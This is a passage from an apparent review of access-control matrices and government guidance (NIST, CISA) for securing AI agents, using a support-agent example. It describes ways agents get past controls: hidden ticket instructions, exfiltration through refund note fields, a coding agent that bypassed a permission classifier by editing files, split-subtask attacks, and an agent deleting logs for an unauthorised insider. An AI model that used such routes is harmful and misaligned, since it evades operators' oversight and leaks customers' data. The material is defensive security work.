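The officer can then test possible fixes on paper with two customers, Anna and Ben. A fix should let the agent send Anna an ordinary reply about her order, but prevent it from sending her record to an outsider, or to Ben if he asks for it in his own ticket.

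| Rule | Reply to Anna | Anna's record to an outsider | Anna's record to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra rule | sent | sent | sent |
| Email only the ticket's customer | sent | blocked | sent |
| Email only the ticket's customer, and read only that customer's record | sent | blocked | blocked |
| No email after reading any record | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| A clerk approves every email | sent after a delay | depends on the clerk | depends on the clerk |

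Restricting recipients alone fails in Ben's case because Ben is a legitimate recipient of replies to his own ticket. The third rule works in all three cases because it also restricts what the agent can read. Code outside the model must take the email address from the customer's record. If the address came from the ticket, anyone who wrote in Anna's name could receive her record. The code also has to know which customer opened the ticket, so the rule depends on authenticating customers.

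Splitting the work between an agent that reads records and another that sends email doesn't help if the first can pass text to the second.

Some research systems check sequences of calls instead of single ones. Zhou and Zhang describe VIGIL, which checks the order of calls and how values move between them, and ToolFence, which checks where sensitive input values come from. PCAS, a system by Palumbo and colleagues, records which results and messages led to which calls and applies written rules to that record. Tallam reports that PCAS raised compliance with policy from 48% to 93%. Such a rule could allow Anna's details to be sent only to Anna.

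These checks cover only the calls that reach them. Tallam cites a study of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which 36.8% of the actions that changed something bypassed the permission classifier because the agent carried them out by editing files. A support agent might have similar gaps. For example, if the refund tool has a free-text note that appears on the recipient's bank statement, the agent can use that note to send data out without email. The officer should look for every field whose contents leave the company.

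### Many permitted reads

An agent that is denied "export all records" but may read one record at a time can still copy the whole database. At five reads a second, it could copy 50,000 customer records in under three hours. Clerks have always had the same permission, but they could never have done this by hand. Restricting the agent to the ticket's customer removes most of this risk, and an hourly cap on reads would help if someone opened thousands of fake tickets.

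Combining information can also reveal facts that no single source contains, which security researchers call aggregation. An auditor could ask the agent to use tickets and customer records to list, by street, everyone who has mentioned an illness. Each read is permitted even though nobody has authorized the resulting list.

Attackers can use the same approach deliberately. Tallam cites an attack that splits a request into harmless-looking subtasks that together violate a company's policy. The attack succeeded in 71% of cases across 14 business scenarios. In another study Tallam cites, agents with web search identified people in anonymised interviews through steps that each looked harmless.

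Aggregation has the weakest remedies of any problem in this review. Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of security mechanism on whether they limit the total information an agent gathers to what its task requires. Eight don't address this, and the other two, which track how information moves or where it came from, address it partly. Database researchers have long known that a series of permitted statistical queries can reveal a protected value, but Surapani and colleagues think the usual remedies, such as adding noise to the answers, don't transfer to agents that combine several tools. For now, the officer can cap volumes, keep unrelated data sources out of the same agent, and have a person approve unusual reports.

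### Agents that call other agents

If the support agent can hand work to other agents, the officer has to follow the permissions along the chain. Red Hat extends the intersection of permissions to everyone in the chain. In its demonstration, Alice may read Engineering and Finance documents. She asks an agent with the same access for a summary, and that agent asks a second agent for a review. The second agent has access to Engineering and Admin documents, but can read only Engineering documents for Alice. Its token names Alice and both agents, so the document service can check all three and an investigator can see who asked whom.

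The intersection is still only an upper limit. Suppose the support agent asks a translation agent to translate a reply, and the translation agent may read tickets and send email. The clerk and the support agent may do both too, so the intersection includes both permissions, even though the translation requires neither. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that an agent should pass on access only to the resources the subtask needs. It also suggests separate limits on which permissions an agent may grant, and an outside check when the agent can't judge whether another agent is trustworthy.

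Products don't necessarily narrow the permissions a user delegated when one agent calls another. In Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud service that Surapani and colleagues examined, the called agent instead runs under permissions attached to a role. For such a system, the matrix needs a row for every agent that the support agent can reach and a column for each agent it may call. Otherwise a reviewer could miss that an agent with few permissions of its own can reach one with many.

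### Tools that change after approval

Suppose a developer later gives the support agent a tool for editing customer records, so that clerks can have it correct addresses. Clerks are allowed to make these corrections, but the new permission breaks a safeguard in another column of the matrix. The email rule relies on the address in the record, so a hidden instruction could now have the agent replace Anna's address with an outsider's and then email Anna's details to the outsider.

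Surapani and colleagues want a new approval whenever an agent gains a tool, a tool's definition changes, or the agent starts delegating to another agent. The officer should also rerun the three test cases, which takes a few minutes and would have revealed the address problem.

An outside supplier that runs a tool can change it without the company's knowledge. Zhou and Zhang describe ETDI, in which suppliers sign numbered versions of their tool definitions. Surapani and colleagues suggest tying an agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its instructions, model and tools, so that changing any of these invalidates the credentials. Neither method detects a change in what a tool does if its definition stays the same.

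### Whether a permission can spread

A matrix can also change through the operations it permits. In Lampson's model, a file's owner may give others access to it, and a "copy flag" on a permission lets its holder pass that permission on. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether anyone can work out in advance what access such changes could eventually give.

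They described a system by its subjects S (the rows), its objects O (the columns) and its matrix P, together with a finite list of commands. Each command tests whether certain cells contain certain permissions, then carries out a fixed series of steps. A step can enter or delete a permission, or create or destroy a subject or object. For example, a command for sharing files might be:

if own ∈ P[owner, file], then enter read into P[friend, file].

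A command "leaks" a permission r if it enters r into a cell that didn't already contain it. The starting matrix is safe for r if no sequence of commands can leak r. Whether an algorithm can determine if the matrix is safe depends on the commands.

| Commands allowed | Can an algorithm decide whether the matrix is safe? |
|---|---|
| Each command has exactly one step | Yes |
| No command creates subjects or objects | Yes, but the general problem probably takes exponential time |
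| Any commands of this form | No algorithm works for every system |

Harrison and colleagues proved the last result by showing that an access matrix can simulate a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. They represented each square of the tape by a subject, and the symbols and the machine's internal state by permissions. Commands imitate the machine's moves and create a new subject whenever the machine needs more tape. One particular permission leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict for every Turing machine whether it will reach that state, so none can decide safety for every matrix.

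This result doesn't prevent anyone from showing that a particular system is safe, as Harrison and colleagues noted. Some leaks are also harmless, since an owner who shares a file has leaked a permission in this sense. Harrison and colleagues therefore advised removing trusted subjects from the matrix before asking whether a permission can leak. The positive result for one-step commands isn't much use, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two steps.

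In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper, but its main results stand. One error was that the analysis of one-step commands ignored deletions, which can matter because the 1976 definition counts deleting a permission and entering it again as a leak. Tripunitara and Li corrected the proof. They also argued that it is more natural to ask whether a permission can reach a cell that lacked it at the start, and showed that no algorithm can answer that question for every system either.

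The question is easy for the support agent because none of its operations changes permissions, creates accounts or starts other agents, so it can't alter the matrix. The record-managing agent in BodySnatcher, however, could create an account and make it an administrator. An officer who finds operations like these in an agent's row should normally refuse them. If a company needs them, it can restrict the kinds of change allowed. The later take-grant model has four kinds, and an algorithm can settle the question for that model in time proportional to the size of the system.

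Safety in this sense covers permissions but not data. Without the rule on reading and email, the support agent could still send Anna's record to Ben, even though its matrix is safe for every permission in it.

### Tables that rate risk or autonomy

Companies often have another table that looks like an access matrix but rates actions by risk or agents by autonomy. Surapani and colleagues propose three levels of risk. Low-risk reads need a narrow token and a log entry. Medium-risk operations need a server-side check. High-risk actions, which include payments, external messages, deletions and permission changes, need a person's approval.

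A table like this has no rows for users, so it can show that a refund needs approval but not that an auditor shouldn't be able to request one. The access matrix shows who may do what, but it uses the same "yes" for reading a ticket and making a refund, though only the refund costs the company money. It makes sense to settle who may do what first, then use the risk levels to fill in the approval column. Applied strictly, these three levels would require approval for every reply the support agent sends. If it sends 400 a day, people would probably start approving them without reading them, a danger that Surapani and colleagues recognise. The officer might reasonably exempt replies that stay within the limits on recipients and records.

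A single label can also stand for many cells. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* describes an agent that manages Azure cloud resources. The customer chooses a level for the agent, "Reader" or "Privileged", which determines the roles it gets on the chosen resources. A Reader agent can request temporary elevation when it needs to act, so its row in the matrix should show both reading and the actions it could take after a user agrees.

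### Eight questions before deployment

Surapani and colleagues offer a checklist for assessing an agent before deployment. They want each answer backed by evidence, such as a written policy, a log extract or a test result. In shortened form, with evidence that would suit the support agent, it reads:

| Question | Evidence for the support agent |
|---|---|
| Can the system trace every important action to a named person? | A refund log that names the clerk and the agent |
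| Can a reviewer read a sub-agent's authority, and is it narrower than its parent's? | None needed until the agent can call others |
| After the agent reads untrusted text, does a payment or message face an extra check? | A test of the recipient rule for email; for refunds, only the limits on amount and number |
| Does revoking a task stop calls that are already waiting? | A test that cancels a task with a refund in the queue |
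| Does any permission depend on the model being truthful about its intent? | Code that ignores a claim by the agent such as "a supervisor agreed" |
| Would a non-expert understand what an approval allows? | None needed while no action requires approval |
| Can a user challenge a completed action? | A log that includes the ticket text the agent had read |
| Could two permitted tools together disclose too much, and does anything limit this? | The three test cases, rerun after each change of tools |

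Surapani and colleagues think most organisations can't yet answer the fifth and eighth questions satisfactorily. The third is also a problem for the support agent. A customer can write a ticket that misleads the agent into paying a €50 refund the company doesn't owe. The clerk and the agent are both allowed to make small refunds, and €50 is within the limit. Code could check the order record for a late delivery or a returned item before releasing the money. Goodwill refunds have no such fact to check, so the company would have to approve them by hand or accept a possible loss of €50 per order.

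## NIST and CISA: what governments ask security officers to check

An officer who can answer Surapani and colleagues' eight questions may also have to satisfy an auditor, who will probably ask which recognised standard the agent meets. NIST has not finished a standard for agents. Its project on agents' identities is still at the planning stage, and its general catalogue of security controls dates from 2020. In May 2026, security agencies from five countries, including CISA in the US, published joint advice on agents.

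### NIST's questions about agents

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible project for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. The February draft consists largely of questions.

The project would cover agents that companies and public bodies run for themselves. Booth and colleagues suggest agents that help staff with everyday work, analyse security data, or write and release software. Language models that answer only from their training data are out of scope, as are systems that just look up documents before answering.

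The first phase also excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it wouldn't help a shop decide how to handle a stranger's shopping agent. Starting with an organisation's own agents is reasonable, because the organisation can register them and choose their credentials. Internal agents that read outside text, such as suppliers' email, are still in scope, and one group of questions covers how to prevent prompt injection and limit the harm when it succeeds.

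| Subject | What NIST asks | Why it is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | Should an agent's identity be fixed or last for one task? | A fixed identity is easier to review. One per task could produce thousands of entries. |
| **Least privilege** | How can anyone set it when an agent's actions are hard to predict? | Permissions wide enough for every plan are too wide for most tasks. |
| **Delegation** | How can an agent act on a person's behalf and prove its authority? | A token can name the agent and the person, but doesn't show that the person wanted this action. |
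| **Logging** | How can agents record their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way? | Software can record a tool call exactly, but a stated intent is only text from the model. |

Booth and colleagues also ask how to decide whether a user may see the result when an agent combines data from several sources. This is the aggregation problem, for which the support agent's security officer had only weak remedies.

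They look for answers mainly in existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP. They also list SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across systems, which could help a company remove an agent from every system. Another candidate, Next Generation Access Control, represents users, resources and policies as a connected graph and can update permissions when a specified event occurs.

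### The response, and where the project stands

NIST took comments until 2 April and received over 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a 10 November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In one response, Spruce Systems (2026) proposed giving an identity and a set of capabilities to the environment an agent runs in, alongside its storage and network access. A reviewer could then inspect one boundary per agent, but like SPIFFE, this approach gives little protection against an intruder who can run code inside the environment.

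The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a summary of the comments on a new online resource hub. The NCCoE now reviews feedback on a rolling basis. It still describes the project as a potential one, with a draft project description to come, so security officers have nothing to comply with yet.

The page uses "SI agent", short for "super intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI agent". The wording of the definition is otherwise nearly identical, so the new term doesn't refer to a more capable kind of agent.

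NIST's *Back to the Future* (Fisher and Galluzzo, 27 August 2026) draws on the comments and argues that companies are repeating old mistakes with agents. People share their passwords with agents, developers use API keys that never expire, and organisations grant broad roles. An agent that runs on an employee's computer under the employee's account is particularly hard to govern, because it can impersonate the employee and a central list of agents may miss it. The paper suggests confining such agents to a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach.

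They consider existing standards good enough to start with, though some gaps remain. Rich Authorization Requests, an addition to OAuth, let a program ask for more specific permissions than a fixed scope allows. Transaction Tokens, another specification, are meant to carry a request's limits from one program to the next, so that delegation narrows authority. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens, which the August article had cited as a draft. Booth and three colleagues continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

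### The joint guidance from CISA and its partners

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) is more direct than NIST's paper and contains more than 100 recommendations. CISA wrote it with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, and announced it on 1 May (CISA, 2026).

The agencies want every agent to have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys or certificate. They also want organisations to keep a register of agents, periodically compare it with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't in the register.

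Credentials that expire when the job is complete should replace long-lived secrets. For high-impact actions, the agencies recommend "just-in-time" credentials, which a system issues only when the agent needs them. The agent should also give fresh cryptographic proof of its identity before each privileged call.

The agencies recommend giving agents only the privileges each task requires. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. They should not delegate authority without approval unless the grant has an expiry time and a record of who gave what to whom. In an invented scenario from the guidance, an agent that installs security patches has write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both, even though the insider isn't in the group allowed to delete logs.

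The people who design or operate the system should decide which actions need human approval, and never leave that choice to the agent. Examples of such actions include system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. A person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

The agencies suggest requiring approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and from several agents and a person for actions with high stakes. This recommendation seems weak because agents that use the same model or read the same malicious email may all make the same mistake. The guidance itself warns that a compromised agent can exploit consensus mechanisms.

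The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This is hard to reconcile with their detailed advice on approving high-impact actions, unless they expect many organisations to ignore the restriction. Malik and colleagues' network agents, for example, already work in critical infrastructure. A security officer might reasonably start from the restriction and require a written reason for each exception.

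These recommendations are not binding by themselves. NSA (2026) is a Cybersecurity Information Sheet, and its disclaimer describes the material as general and not legal advice. A regulator or customer could still require an organisation to follow parts of it. The organisation would then have to decide which recommendations matter most, because the agencies don't rank them.

### Four established controls

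NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53, is the general catalogue of controls. US federal agencies must select controls from it for their systems. Most private companies that use it do so by choice or because a contract requires it.

NIST plans to adapt the catalogue to AI through "control overlays". NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls and extra guidance, tailored from a standard baseline. The proposed use cases include single agents and systems of several agents, but the annotated outline NIST offers is for predictive AI. For now, security officers have to apply the general controls to agents without the help of an overlay.

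Four of these controls cover most of what an access matrix is for.

| Control | What the matrix shows | What tests or logs must show |
|---|---|---|
| **AC-2, account management** | known agents, and operations that create accounts | agents that nobody listed, and accounts that nobody uses |
| **AC-3, access enforcement** | which calls should succeed or fail | whether they do |
| **AC-5, separation of duties** | rows that contain both halves of a sensitive job | whether one person can complete the job through several agents |
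| **AC-6, least privilege** | permissions granted | permissions used, and tasks that work without them |

AC-2 covers an account from approval to removal. Officers can test this in practice by following the joint guidance's advice to compare the register of agents with the agents that logs show to be running. The organisation should block any running agent that isn't registered, and somebody should probably revoke the credentials of any registered agent that isn't running. Zscaler's unused Drift connection would have been in the second group. The comparison misses an unregistered agent that works through an employee's own account, because the logs show only the employee. To find one, the officer would have to inspect employees' machines or look for activity too fast for a person.

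AC-3 requires the system to apply the approved permissions. In the support agent's final design, 10 of the 18 cells were open, so the officer can try 10 calls that should succeed and 8 that should fail. In another scenario from the joint guidance, an agent keeps relying on permission decisions made at start-up. To test for this, the officer makes an allowed call, removes the permission while the agent is running, and repeats the call. If the second call succeeds, the officer should keep trying until it fails and record how long that took.

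AC-5 divides a sensitive job so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, one employee might enter a supplier's bank details and another approve the payment. A matrix row that holds both permissions is an obvious warning. With agents, one person may control both permissions even if they are in separate rows, because the same clerk can start both agents or one agent can call the other. The joint guidance's suggested roles of "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator" don't prevent this unless the handoffs between them are also limited. The officer should therefore try to complete the whole job from one login. The log should name different people as the payment's requester and approver, though this is little proof that two people were involved if the login is as weak as ServiceNow's was before the BodySnatcher fix.

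AC-6 applies to users and to processes acting on their behalf, so it covered agents before anyone wrote guidance about them. AC-6 doesn't address NIST's question about unpredictable actions. The officer can reuse the support agent's log and the replay of old tickets as evidence.

### Approval fatigue

The joint guidance and many of the systems described earlier rely on a person to stop harmful actions. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that people learn to click "allow" without thinking when agents ask for approval too often.

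Their evidence comes from ordinary logins. In "MFA bombing", an attacker sends a user so many sign-in prompts that the user eventually approves one. Fisher and Galluzzo call this well documented but give no figures, and the comparison with agents is imperfect. A harmful request from an agent may be harder to notice than an unexpected sign-in prompt, because it arrives among many legitimate requests during work the user asked for.

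The joint guidance has no figures on reviewers' accuracy either. In Shi and colleagues' tests of Progent, no attack got past a security-conscious reviewer, but an officer can't learn from that result how many reviewers are careful or how long they stay careful.

The workload alone can make careful review impossible. If the support agent sends 400 emails a day, a reviewer who spends one minute on each needs six hours and 40 minutes. At five seconds each, the review takes about 33 minutes, but five seconds is barely enough to check the recipient.

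An officer can measure a team's attention by adding harmless test requests that reviewers ought to refuse. If reviewers refuse all 20 requests in a test, the true rate of mistaken approvals could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. A test this small can reveal a bad process, but passing it doesn't show that the process is good. The ordinary approval log is weaker evidence, because a 99% approval rate might come from careless reviewers or from an agent that rarely asks for anything unreasonable. Decision times are more useful, because a reviewer who approves a long email in two seconds can't have read it.

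Reducing the number of approval requests probably helps more than telling people to concentrate. Fisher and Galluzzo mention "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of planned actions. This should work well for a routine job, but an agent that often changes its plan would need approval repeatedly.

They also point out a danger in the prompts themselves. Through an MCP feature called elicitation, an agent can ask the user for more information during a task, which could include a password. A user who supplies it lets the agent impersonate them. MCP's rules warn against using elicitation for sensitive information, and an officer can give staff the simpler rule of never typing a credential in reply to an agent.

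### Continuous checks and scheduled reviews

The joint guidance recommends that a central service verify identity and authorization for every request. The best argument for this is that attackers can finish before a periodic review catches them. The attacker who stole Cloudflare's support cases exported them in under four minutes, so even a daily review would have come too late. Malik and colleagues' network system showed that the checks don't have to be slow.

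In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof in support of continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The proof extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. It concerns AI security in general and does not address permission reviews.

A check on each request can only compare it with the existing rules. If somebody had mistakenly given the support agent permission to export all records, the check would have allowed every export. The joint guidance describes a hypothetical procurement agent with this problem. Its owners gave it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and considered its permissions only at deployment. When an attacker takes over one of its tools, the payments the agent approves are within its permissions and set off no alert. In a scheduled review, someone can ask whether the agent should have those permissions.

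How long a mistake survives depends on how often people review and how well. Suppose mistakes appear at random times, reviews take place every T days, and each review catches a given mistake with probability q. On average, the mistake lasts

T/2 + T(1 − q)/q days.

With quarterly reviews (T = 90) that catch 80% of mistakes, a mistaken permission lasts 67.5 days on average. With monthly reviews (T = 30) that catch only half, it lasts 45 days. In this model, the monthly reviews remove mistakes sooner even though each one catches fewer. But the model assumes that each review is independent, and a reviewer who approved a permission in May without understanding it may well do the same in June. SP 800-53 lets each organisation choose how often to review.

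The agencies acknowledge that agents are hard to monitor because they produce large, repetitive logs, can work faster than people can watch them, and may use tools that the monitoring doesn't cover. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, which include validating and securing the monitors. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them.

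It defines an "SI control incident" as a significant action that breaches the operator's controls and that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. This excludes successful prompt injections, which an attacker directs, so an officer who borrows the definition has to cover them in the organisation's ordinary incident plan.

Software can do most of the routine comparison. It can check every call, compare the register with running agents each day, and show the reviewer only the permissions that have changed since the last approval. Reviewers are more likely to think about each permission when they see four new ones than when they see 400 old ones. Somebody should still read the whole matrix once or twice a year, because a bad permission that was there from the start will never appear in a list of changes.
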